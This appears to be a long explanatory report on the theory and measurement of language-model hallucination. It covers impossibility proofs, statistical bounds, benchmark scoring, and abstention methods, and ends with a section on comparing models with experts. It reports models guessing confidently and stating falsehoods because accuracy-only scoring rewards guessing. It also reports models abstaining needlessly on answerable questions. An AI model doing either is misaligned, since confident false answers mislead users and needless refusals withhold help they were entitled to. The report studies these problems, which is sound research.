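The true answer to question 1 is the opposite of model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 is the opposite of model 2's, and so on down the diagonal. Each model therefore gets at least one question wrong, however it answers the others. The construction also works for an infinite list of models, because there are infinitely many questions. Georg Cantor used the same idea in the 19th century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

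Xu and colleagues apply the diagonal argument to the list of all programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which they say includes every existing language model. More training doesn't help, because the list includes each stage of a model's training. If the questions allow many possible answers, they can also define the true answer to question *i* to differ from the answers of all the first *i* models. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second onward, and so on, so every model is wrong infinitely often.

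However, this ground truth depends on the list of models. For every model there is a computable truth that it can't learn, but no computable truth is out of reach for all models, because a program that calculates the truth is itself right on every question. That program would have to be slower than the models on the list. Xu and colleagues have shown that no single training procedure can find the right program for every possible truth.

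### The halting problem

The halting problem leads to a similar conclusion without relying on a ground truth built to contradict a model. The problem is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose a model always answers either "stops" or "runs forever" when asked whether a program will stop. A programmer can write a program, D, that contains a copy of the model and uses it to predict whether D will stop. D runs forever if the model answers "stops" and stops at once if it answers "runs forever", so either answer is wrong.

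The model must also be wrong about infinitely many programs. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, point out that if it were wrong about only finitely many, an engineer could add a table of the correct answers and get a perfect method, which Turing proved impossible. Random sampling doesn't help either. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, consider a model that gives the right answer with a probability above one half for all but finitely many programs. A computer could work out the more likely answer each time, and so solve the halting problem.

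Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about training does not apply to a model that can consult a database or a calculator, because such a model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. But a model with a calculator is still a computer program, so the halting argument applies to it.

Turing said in 1947 that nobody can expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent. In the same passage, quoted in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), he added that theorems to this effect do not establish how intelligent a machine could be if it is not claimed to be infallible.

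### Are the premises reasonable?

The answers to real questions aren't chosen by an opponent who has studied the model. Learning can succeed completely if the truth belongs to a more limited set of functions, and Xu and colleagues prove this for any set of computable functions that a program can list. The learner keeps the first function on the list that fits all the examples so far. If the examples eventually cover every input, each wrong function ahead of the true one will conflict with some example, so the learner finds the true function after finitely many examples and keeps it. However, the learner can't confirm that it has found the true function, and nobody has shown that the answers to ordinary questions belong to such a set.

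The demand for a definite answer is harder to defend. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that "I don't know" is not simply a wrong answer. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argue that whenever a model answers a question it did not see in training, some possible ground truth would make its answer wrong. This is correct, but it is equally true of people, because no finite set of observations logically guarantees an answer about a new case. Most such answers can still be right.

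As for the premise that one failure anywhere counts, Bowen Xu points out that real inputs have a limited length. That makes their number finite, so a big enough table could hold every answer. But nobody could build the table, because 26 letters and a space allow about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. More importantly, nobody will ever send most of those messages.

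### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that some ground truth makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs. They argue that in practice the error rate matters, not the number of inputs that could produce an error. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many questions, but its error rate is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

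They prove that, given enough data, a certain training procedure will almost certainly produce a model whose error rate is below any level a developer chooses. The procedure works for any ground truth that gives each input at least one acceptable answer, including ground truths that no computer could calculate. A model can therefore make errors only rarely even where a flawless model is impossible.

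The training questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as users' later questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call the second requirement a strong assumption, but say it would essentially be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were acceptable. To know in advance how much data is enough, the developer also needs some information about how quickly questions become rarer as they get longer. Without it, the error rate still falls eventually, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every distribution.

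The procedure in the proof is a "rote memorizer". It stores each training question with its answer, returns that answer if the question is repeated, and returns a blank for any other question. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question that users ask. But the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters, made only of letters and spaces, the paper's formula requires about 10³⁴ examples to achieve an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and a trillion is 10¹².

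No procedure can avoid this problem without further assumptions. If the training set is smaller than half the number of possible questions, the expected error rate is at least 50% for some ground truth and some distribution.

These requirements don't weaken the reply to Xu and colleagues, which needs only one procedure that makes infinitely many errors but has a low error rate. But they make the theorem very weak evidence that real models will become reliable. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. That is fair, though the data can fall short by 10³⁴ examples, which no developer could supply. They acknowledge that a guarantee with a practical amount of data would need stronger assumptions about natural language.

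The assumption that later questions follow the training distribution is also doubtful. Bowen Xu argues that a system in an open world can't rely on the future matching its past experience, and so will sometimes generalize wrongly. Facts change too, so someone who learned long ago that the capital of China is Chang'an would now be wrong. People who search for a model's failures also change the distribution by asking questions that used to be rare. Even when the distribution is stable, testing can only put an upper bound on the error rate, by the rule of three.

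### How much a never-wrong system can answer

A model that may abstain can avoid a wrong answer about D in the halting problem by saying "I don't know." The question is then how much it can answer without ever being wrong.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers mathematical theories that are strong enough to describe how computer programs work and are consistent, meaning that they never prove both a sentence and its negation. The usual axioms for whole numbers with addition and multiplication are an example. Such a theory proves some sentences, refutes others by proving their negations, and does neither for the rest. Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every sentence the theory proves and "no" to every sentence it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the others.

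The reason is again self-reference. For any such program, a logician can write a sentence, R, that means "the program does not answer yes to R". Because the program always finishes, the steps of its calculation can be turned into a proof, within the theory, of what it answers. If the program answers "yes", the theory refutes R, so the right answer was "no". If it answers "no" or abstains, the theory proves R, so the right answer was "yes". The program therefore either answers R wrongly or abstains on a sentence that has a proof.

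Imamura presents this as a consequence of known theorems and notes that it is not an estimate of how often real models err. The result still allows a program to answer many questions without ever being wrong. For example, the program could search every proof up to a million symbols long, answer when it found a proof or a refutation, and otherwise abstain. A higher limit would let it answer more, but no limit would be high enough for every provable sentence. A program allowed to run forever could cover all the provable and refutable sentences by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time, but it would never reply about sentences that have neither.

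Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, describe a question that people can answer but a never-wrong model can't. Suppose a model is never wrong and always replies, though it may reply "I don't know". A program D queries the model about whether D stops, then runs forever if the model answers "stops" and stops after any other reply. The model can't answer "stops", because that answer would be wrong. Anyone who trusts the model never to be wrong can therefore prove that it will give some other reply and that D will stop.

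Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. But their definition of human-level reasoning requires a system to solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. A model that failed only on D and similar programs would not meet this definition, although few users would notice its failures.

Abstaining can work well even on problems where always answering leads to errors. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest possible time. The solution is to use only the faster treatment, which takes two seconds if the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second. But a question can also give each rate as a program that calculates more and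 more of its digits. Two rates that agree for a million digits may be equal or may differ at the next digit. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system that accepts every such description and always answers will be wrong infinitely often.

They also prove that a system with a time limit can avoid these errors. It answers only when it has a correct logical explanation, and says "I don't know" if time runs out. With enough time it can solve every problem in their collection except one, which has more than one correct answer.

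Bastounis and colleagues can write down questions that a system forced to answer will get wrong. They bound the length of these questions at roughly the length of the system's own program plus 3,300 characters. A frontier model's program includes billions of numbers set by training, so such a question would be far too long for a prompt. Shorter questions that the system will get wrong also exist.

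### Domains with a perfect procedure

Some parts of mathematics are simple enough that these limits don't apply. Presburger arithmetic deals with statements about whole numbers that use addition and order but not multiplication. It can express the statement that every number is even or odd, for example, because an even number is some number added to itself. An algorithm can correctly decide every statement in Presburger arithmetic, so a system can be right on every input in this domain, even though there are infinitely many. Imamura notes that a perfect procedure also exists for statements about real numbers that use both addition and multiplication.

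A procedure that always gives the right answer can be very slow. In the worst case, deciding a Presburger statement of length *n* takes at least about 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps, where *c* is a positive constant. If *c* were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. Xu and colleagues therefore list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which current models must hallucinate. But a model could answer short statements correctly and abstain on long ones.

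A model may also fail at a task that has an easy procedure. Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues asked five models to list every seven-character string made from the letters "a" and "b". There are only 128 such strings, but all five models failed. GPT-4 Turbo could list the five-character strings made from "a", "b" and "c", but not those made from "x", "y" and "z".

Xu and colleagues consider the failures consistent with their theory, which predicts that models will fail as the lists grow exponentially longer. But computability theory can't explain a failure to write out 128 strings, and changing the letters doesn't make the task harder to compute. A short program could have produced the lists, but the prompt included an instruction not to respond with one.

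### A claim about confidence

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, instead examines how a model combines the knowledge held in its parts. Karpowicz treats the parts as bidders in an auction, competing to shape the answer. Ideally, the answer would report the parts' knowledge truthfully, show no more confidence than they supplied, involve every relevant part, and be the best that their knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the parts can meet all four conditions when they compete over a fact that they all hold.

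The proof assumes this auction model and a particular way of accounting for what each part contributes. Karpowicz says the proof doesn't show that every model or every query must fail, and that an overconfident answer can still be true. In a version of the theorem for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the amount of excess confidence depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, which doesn't affect the model's output. The result therefore sets no minimum error rate and doesn't rule out any of the four kinds of flawless model.

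### What the theorems leave possible

Computability theory shows that no model can always be right if its inputs can include any question about whether a program stops. A model can still avoid all wrong answers, but only by abstaining on some questions that have provable answers. It can also be rarely wrong on a stated distribution of questions, or always right in some domains. These include, in principle, any finite set of questions with fixed answers, because a table could hold the answers.

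These statements are about which programs can exist, and training may not find those programs. A statistical argument that doesn't depend on computability gives a lower bound on how often certain models produce false statements after learning to predict text.

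## Whether training makes false answers unavoidable, and what abstaining can do

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and, among other things, to make fewer false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove that a good base model will make false statements at a certain rate even if every sentence in its training text is true.

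The reason is that predicting text well is different from telling the truth. One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of its good reviews. People often post such things, so a good predictor of text should give sentences like this a fairly high probability. But when a model generates one itself, the combination of person, food, place and day is almost certainly false.

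### Facts seen once

A method devised by Alan Turing estimates how often a base model will do this. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 200 are about people who appear only once, and the other 800 are about 100 celebrities who appear eight times each. By Turing's estimate, the next birthday statement from the same source has a 200/1,000, or 20%, chance of being about someone new.

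If we set aside one of the 1,000 statements at random, the chance that the other 999 don't mention the same person is exactly the share of statements about people who appear only once. A new statement from the same source has almost the same chance of being about someone the 1,000 statements don't mention.

If a base model imitates this source closely, about 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be about new people. Because birthdays follow no pattern, the model can only guess these, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong. So about 20% of its birthday statements will be false.

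The 20% is a share of statements, not of people; two thirds of the people in this example appear only once. The errors don't have to involve those people, because the model may have memorized their birthdays. Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the training text left out.

### Is this output valid?

Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general bound, which also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. It links the ability to produce valid statements to the ability to recognize them.

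All the plausible statements a model could make are divided into a set *V* of |*V*| valid statements and a set *E* of |*E*| errors. The training text, which is assumed to contain no errors, has probability distribution *p*, and the base model's output has distribution *p̂*. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* gives to statements in *E*.

Now suppose a tester flips a coin. On heads, the tester draws a statement from the training distribution *p*. On tails, the tester picks one of the errors, each with equal probability. The task is to decide whether the statement is valid. Any language model can do this with a simple rule, which is to accept a statement if *p̂* gives it a probability above 1/|*E*| and reject it otherwise. The share of these decisions that are wrong is called err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The bound is

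err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that *p̂* and *p* give to the statements above the threshold. It is small if the model gives this group of statements about the same total probability as the training text does.

The proof covers two ways the rule can go wrong, one of which is accepting an error. Each error has a 1/(2|*E*|) chance of coming up in the test, and the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|*E*|. The model therefore generates these errors at least twice as often as they cause mistakes in the test.

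The rule can also reject a valid statement. Let *b* be the share of the training text that consists of statements below the threshold. These statements are all valid, so rejecting them adds *b*/2 to err_iiv. The model gives all below-threshold statements a total probability of at least *b* − δ. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *b* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

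For example, suppose the training distribution covers 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, and "I don't know" is also valid. The rule rejects the 200 true statements the model hasn't learned, which come up in 10% of tests, so err_iiv is 10%. The table compares three models with this knowledge.

| What the model does about the other 200 people | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
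|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a date, as often as the text mentions them | 0% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Says "I don't know" equally often | 20% | None | 0% |
| Never mentions them | 20% | None | 0% |

The first model imitates the training text and makes almost exactly as many errors as the bound requires. The other two avoid errors by departing from the text.

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that uses the share of facts seen once. With a probability of at least 99%,

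err ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*꜀| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, each a question with a response. *s* is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and |*E*꜀| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If *s* is 20% and δ is zero, the lower bound is 18.9% with a billion examples and 7.7% with a million, and there is no bound with 100,000. The usual summary, that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear once, therefore holds only for very large amounts of data.

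The bound can't be made much stronger. Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorizes every answer in its training data and guesses uniformly at random on questions whose answers it hasn't seen. Its δ is zero, and its error rate is almost exactly *s* when *N* is large.

### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that δ is small. Pretraining pushes δ down by penalizing the model whenever it gives a low probability to the text that comes next. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty. A model that can make this adjustment will tend to learn it.

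Kalai and Vempala call this property calibration, but it differs from agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The second model in the table has a δ of 20%, yet its stated confidence could match how often it is right perfectly. The evidence from real models is indirect. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after further training, but choosing among four letters is a much narrower task than generating statements.

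Another assumption is that the model has no information beyond its training examples. A model that can search the web may find a birthday that its training text left out. Finding it lowers err_iiv and therefore the bound, but searching doesn't help with a date nobody has published.

The bound also applies only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because the model can learn the rule. The bound doesn't predict errors about capital cities either, because they appear many times in the training text.

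Facts that appear only once in the training data don't explain invented references either, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Books and articles are usually listed in many places, such as authors' websites and library catalogs, so few of them should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

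The general bound covers such cases because a poor model can have a high err_iiv even when the facts follow a pattern. For example, some older language models predicted each word from only the previous two. Those two words don't show whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" appears earlier in the sentence. Any such model gets at least half of these completions wrong if both sentences are equally common. Better models don't have this problem, so it isn't a permanent limit.

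Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A base model learns how often writers admit ignorance, which has little to do with what the model itself has learned. An obituary writer knows the subject's date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will confidently state a date even when it hasn't learned the right one.

### Why further training can escape the bound

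After pretraining, developers no longer train a model only to match its training text, so they can reward it for saying "I don't know" far more often than people do in writing. This raises δ, and once δ is large enough, the bound no longer implies that the model must make errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

A 2025 preprint from OpenAI describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This proves that hallucinations are avoidable in principle, but it shows little about how much a system as broad as a frontier model could answer without error. Computability theory also shows that a system that always replies and is never wrong must say "I don't know" to some questions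 with provable answers.

OpenAI's view that hallucinations are avoidable is consistent with its view that accuracy will never reach 100%. Suppose a test has 100 questions and five cannot be answered, perhaps because they ask for birthdays that no one recorded. A model that abstains on those five and answers the rest correctly has an accuracy of 95% and makes no false statements.

The preprint lists several other works that describe hallucination as a permanent limit, including a 2024 *Scientific American* article headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating" and the computability paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper can give the same impression, but they say explicitly that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Anyone who cites that result as a limit on today's chatbots has to show that the chatbots still have a small δ after further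 training.

The preprint also mentions a theoretical result that is closer to a permanent limit. Kalavasis and colleagues, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan, studied models that generalize beyond their training text. They found that, for broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. This doesn't rule out a model that avoids errors by producing only part of that range.

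### Why guessing pays

Further training has reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it averages 64 correct answers and 36 wrong ones. A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy will pick the one that guesses.

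Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so "I don't know" could still score below a hallucination.

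Abstaining can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's abstentions lowered its accuracy to 16.0%, below the older o4-mini's 20.6%. When they told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

In the same results, GPT-5-mini gained little from guessing. When its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of questions, its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points. It had mostly abstained on questions that it would have got wrong.

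This is good evidence that accuracy rewards guessing, but weaker evidence that benchmarks are the main reason hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much different scoring would change the models companies release. Companies also set their own training rewards, and can penalize errors even if public leaderboards don't. OpenAI, which employs or has employed three of the four authors, released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy.

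### Penalties for wrong answers

An old remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams do. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *L*

Answering scores above zero on average only when the model's confidence, *c*, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. At 60% confidence, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain and score 0.

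| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.0 |

AA-Omniscience's net score applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, but the right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a test's prompt doesn't state the penalty, a cautious model may score badly simply because it responds as if errors were more serious than the penalty implies.

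Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They want developers of popular benchmarks in areas such as programming and science to adopt open rubrics, because separate hallucination tests get less attention.

### The SimpleQA experiment

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know".

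The published scores at penalties of 0 and 1 are enough to work out how many answers were right and how many were wrong. The table gives these figures for questions that did not mention a penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

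The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. But it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so using it would lower their scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

The researchers repeated the test with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The check improved every model's score at every penalty. Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

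However, the models didn't adjust enough. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, though Kalai and colleagues report one exception. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. At a penalty of 9, the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 90% of a model's answers were right.

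The experiment shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a safer system looks better or worse, but not that developers would train more honest models if benchmarks changed. It used only short factual questions and the four models' default settings, so it isn't a fair ranking of them.

At a penalty of zero, abstaining can't raise a score, so the researchers changed the check and had the model choose the better of its two answers. This raised scores by only one or two points. The finding that the check helps at every penalty therefore combines results from two different techniques.

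Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty for wrong answers and still guess confidently in ordinary conversation, so tests without a stated penalty are still needed.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train a model to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and add a separate system that decides which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They used a scoring rule equivalent to a stated penalty and tested it at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, which they had not used in training.

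When the original model was told only the threshold, it answered 79% of questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and got 43% of those answers wrong. The researchers then tried four versions of reinforcement learning, which trains the model on questions using rewards based on the scoring rule. The trained models answered only 28% to 46% of questions, with error rates of 22% to 31%. But their average scores were close to zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. No version was consistently better than the others across repeated training runs.

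One difficulty is that the training method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If every response is an attempt to answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount. The comparison between them doesn't change, so the model can learn about the higher penalty for errors only from groups that include both answers and abstentions.

The separate system worked better. Terven and colleagues used 8,000 graded examples to train a copy of the model to predict whether an answer was right, and showed an answer only if the predicted probability exceeded the threshold. They compared it with a simpler filter that asked the original model whether its answer was true and adjusted the model's confidence using past results. On TriviaQA, the trained copy raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among shown answers from 23.0% to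 14.5%.

The selector worked less well on NQ-Open, a second set of questions that it had not been trained on. It showed answers to only 9.5% of the questions, and the grader marked 43% of those answers wrong, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The grader had rejected some valid answers because of their wording. The researchers found some of these mistakes in a partial review, and correcting them brought the selector's score closer to zero but not above it.

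These results show that a system can learn to abstain on one kind of question and still be overconfident on another. They come from one small model and a modest amount of training, so they don't show how well a frontier developer could do.

### How a model decides whether to answer

Some models answer a question even when their internal calculations contain signs that it is unanswerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The questions included some with no definite answer and some whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information.

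The researchers looked at the scores a model computes for each possible first token of its response. Some tokens usually begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and the rest usually begin an answer. The researchers subtracted the highest score among the abstention tokens from the highest score among the others. A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. The sign of this margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

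The margin also partly indicated whether a question was answerable. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. But 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, so the signal was often too weak to stop the model from answering.

The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the models to find out which ones were responsible, and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They also applied pressure to open or close every gate, and looked for components whose gates did not move with it. In a typical model, about 5% of components mattered. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstaining in later ones.

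Amplifying these components confirmed that they affected the decision. Moderately strengthening the ones that favor abstaining cut false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unnecessary abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening them by a factor of up to 1,000 still did not eliminate false answers.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate network that uses these components to decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin, and it cut unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as these figures suggest, false answers fell only from about 30% to 25%. Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions.

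The method also improved decisions in two larger models, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. But the study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. A wrong answer about someone's birthday may involve a different mechanism, because nothing in the question shows that the model lacks the answer.

### What abstaining costs

The most obvious drawback of abstaining is that the system answers fewer questions. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, the original model gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions. With the trained selector, users would have seen about 26 right answers and between four and five wrong ones. The system withheld about 19 right answers to avoid about 30 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

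Abstentions are also unhelpful when the model could have answered. The models Nguyen and colleagues tested leaned toward abstaining on almost a third of answerable questions. A user who often gets "I don't know" in reply to easy questions may stop using the model or stop taking its abstentions seriously.

Users may also prefer confident answers, since a false one often looks as good as a true one until somebody checks it. If so, competition for users would reward guessing even if every benchmark penalized it. WildBench's instructions rate a flawed answer above an unhelpful one, which is some evidence for this preference, but they reflect the designers' judgment rather than users' measured choices.

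A model can reduce these drawbacks by giving a less specific answer instead of none. The OpenAI preprint gives the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" when the model is asked for a date and isn't sure of the day. A user may find this more useful than "I don't know", and it is less likely to be false than "September 30". But a benchmark that accepts only an exact date would mark it wrong, so rewarding this kind of answer also requires a grader that can give partial credit.

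## What it means to outperform an expert: mathematics, programming and cryptography

Whether a model outperforms experts depends on which experts it is compared with, the tasks, the conditions and the measure. A claim that leaves out any of these is ambiguous. For example, a model can do better than one group of experts and worse than another on the same problems.

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI held a competition at MIT in which about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, tried 23 problems from FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems. It outperformed the average team, which solved between four and five, but not the best team, which solved six, or all the teams combined, which solved eight different problems.

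### The parts of the claim

The more experts take part in a comparison, the harder it is for a model to beat the best of them. Suppose experts' scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. On average, the best of five experts drawn at random from this population will score about 77, and the best of 50 about 94. A model that scores 85 would usually beat the best of the small group and lose to the best of the large one.

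The conditions for comparing a model with an expert include time, tools, cost and the number of attempts. If a model makes 100 attempts and a checker picks out one that worked, its score is pass@100, and the experts should also be allowed repeated attempts. Cost matters when deciding whom to hire. A model that uses $100,000 of computing on a problem should be compared with the experts that $100,000 would pay for.

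The average is only one way to measure performance. In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, testers also count how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that the model is more efficient than a typical player, but it doesn't show that the model beats the most efficient one, or how badly it does on the other 4% of levels. In some jobs the worst case matters most, so an engineer who makes slightly more mistakes than a model may still be the better choice if none of the engineer's mistakes are dangerous.

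The choice of tasks is the easiest part of a claim to outperform experts to overlook, since a benchmark covers only what its designers could test. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* says its data couldn't measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures, generalizes existing results or applies a technique from one field to a seemingly unrelated one. A model could outperform mathematicians at solving set problems and still be worse at these parts of the job.

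### What a sound human baseline needs

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues used a checklist to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to compare people and models reliably, although developers often claim "superhuman" performance.

A common fault in comparisons between models and experts is testing too few experts. Suppose five experts score an average of 60, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error of their average is 15/√5, or 6.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41 to 79. A model that scores 75 is within that interval, so the test hasn't shown that it is better than the average expert. With 50 experts and the same average and spread, the interval would be about 56 to 64, and the model would be clearly ahead.

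More participants help only if they have the right skills and try hard. Someone who earns a flat fee has little reason to persist with a difficult question. If many participants give up on problems they could have solved, the baseline is too low and the model looks better than it is. Paying for correct answers reduces this problem. Contests largely avoid it, because the participants have trained for months and want to win.

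Unequal time is harder to correct afterwards because researchers rarely report how much time people had. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that work with images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Only one report gave the screen resolution, which matters if the task is to find a small detail in a photograph.

A baseline can also leave out the people who fail. METR's time horizons rely mostly on the times of engineers who completed a task, which probably makes the tasks look quicker for people than they are.

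Better reporting would expose many of these faults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers state how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard, which covers more than baselines. The developers reported many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted some from all three reports.

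### Contests with nearly equal conditions

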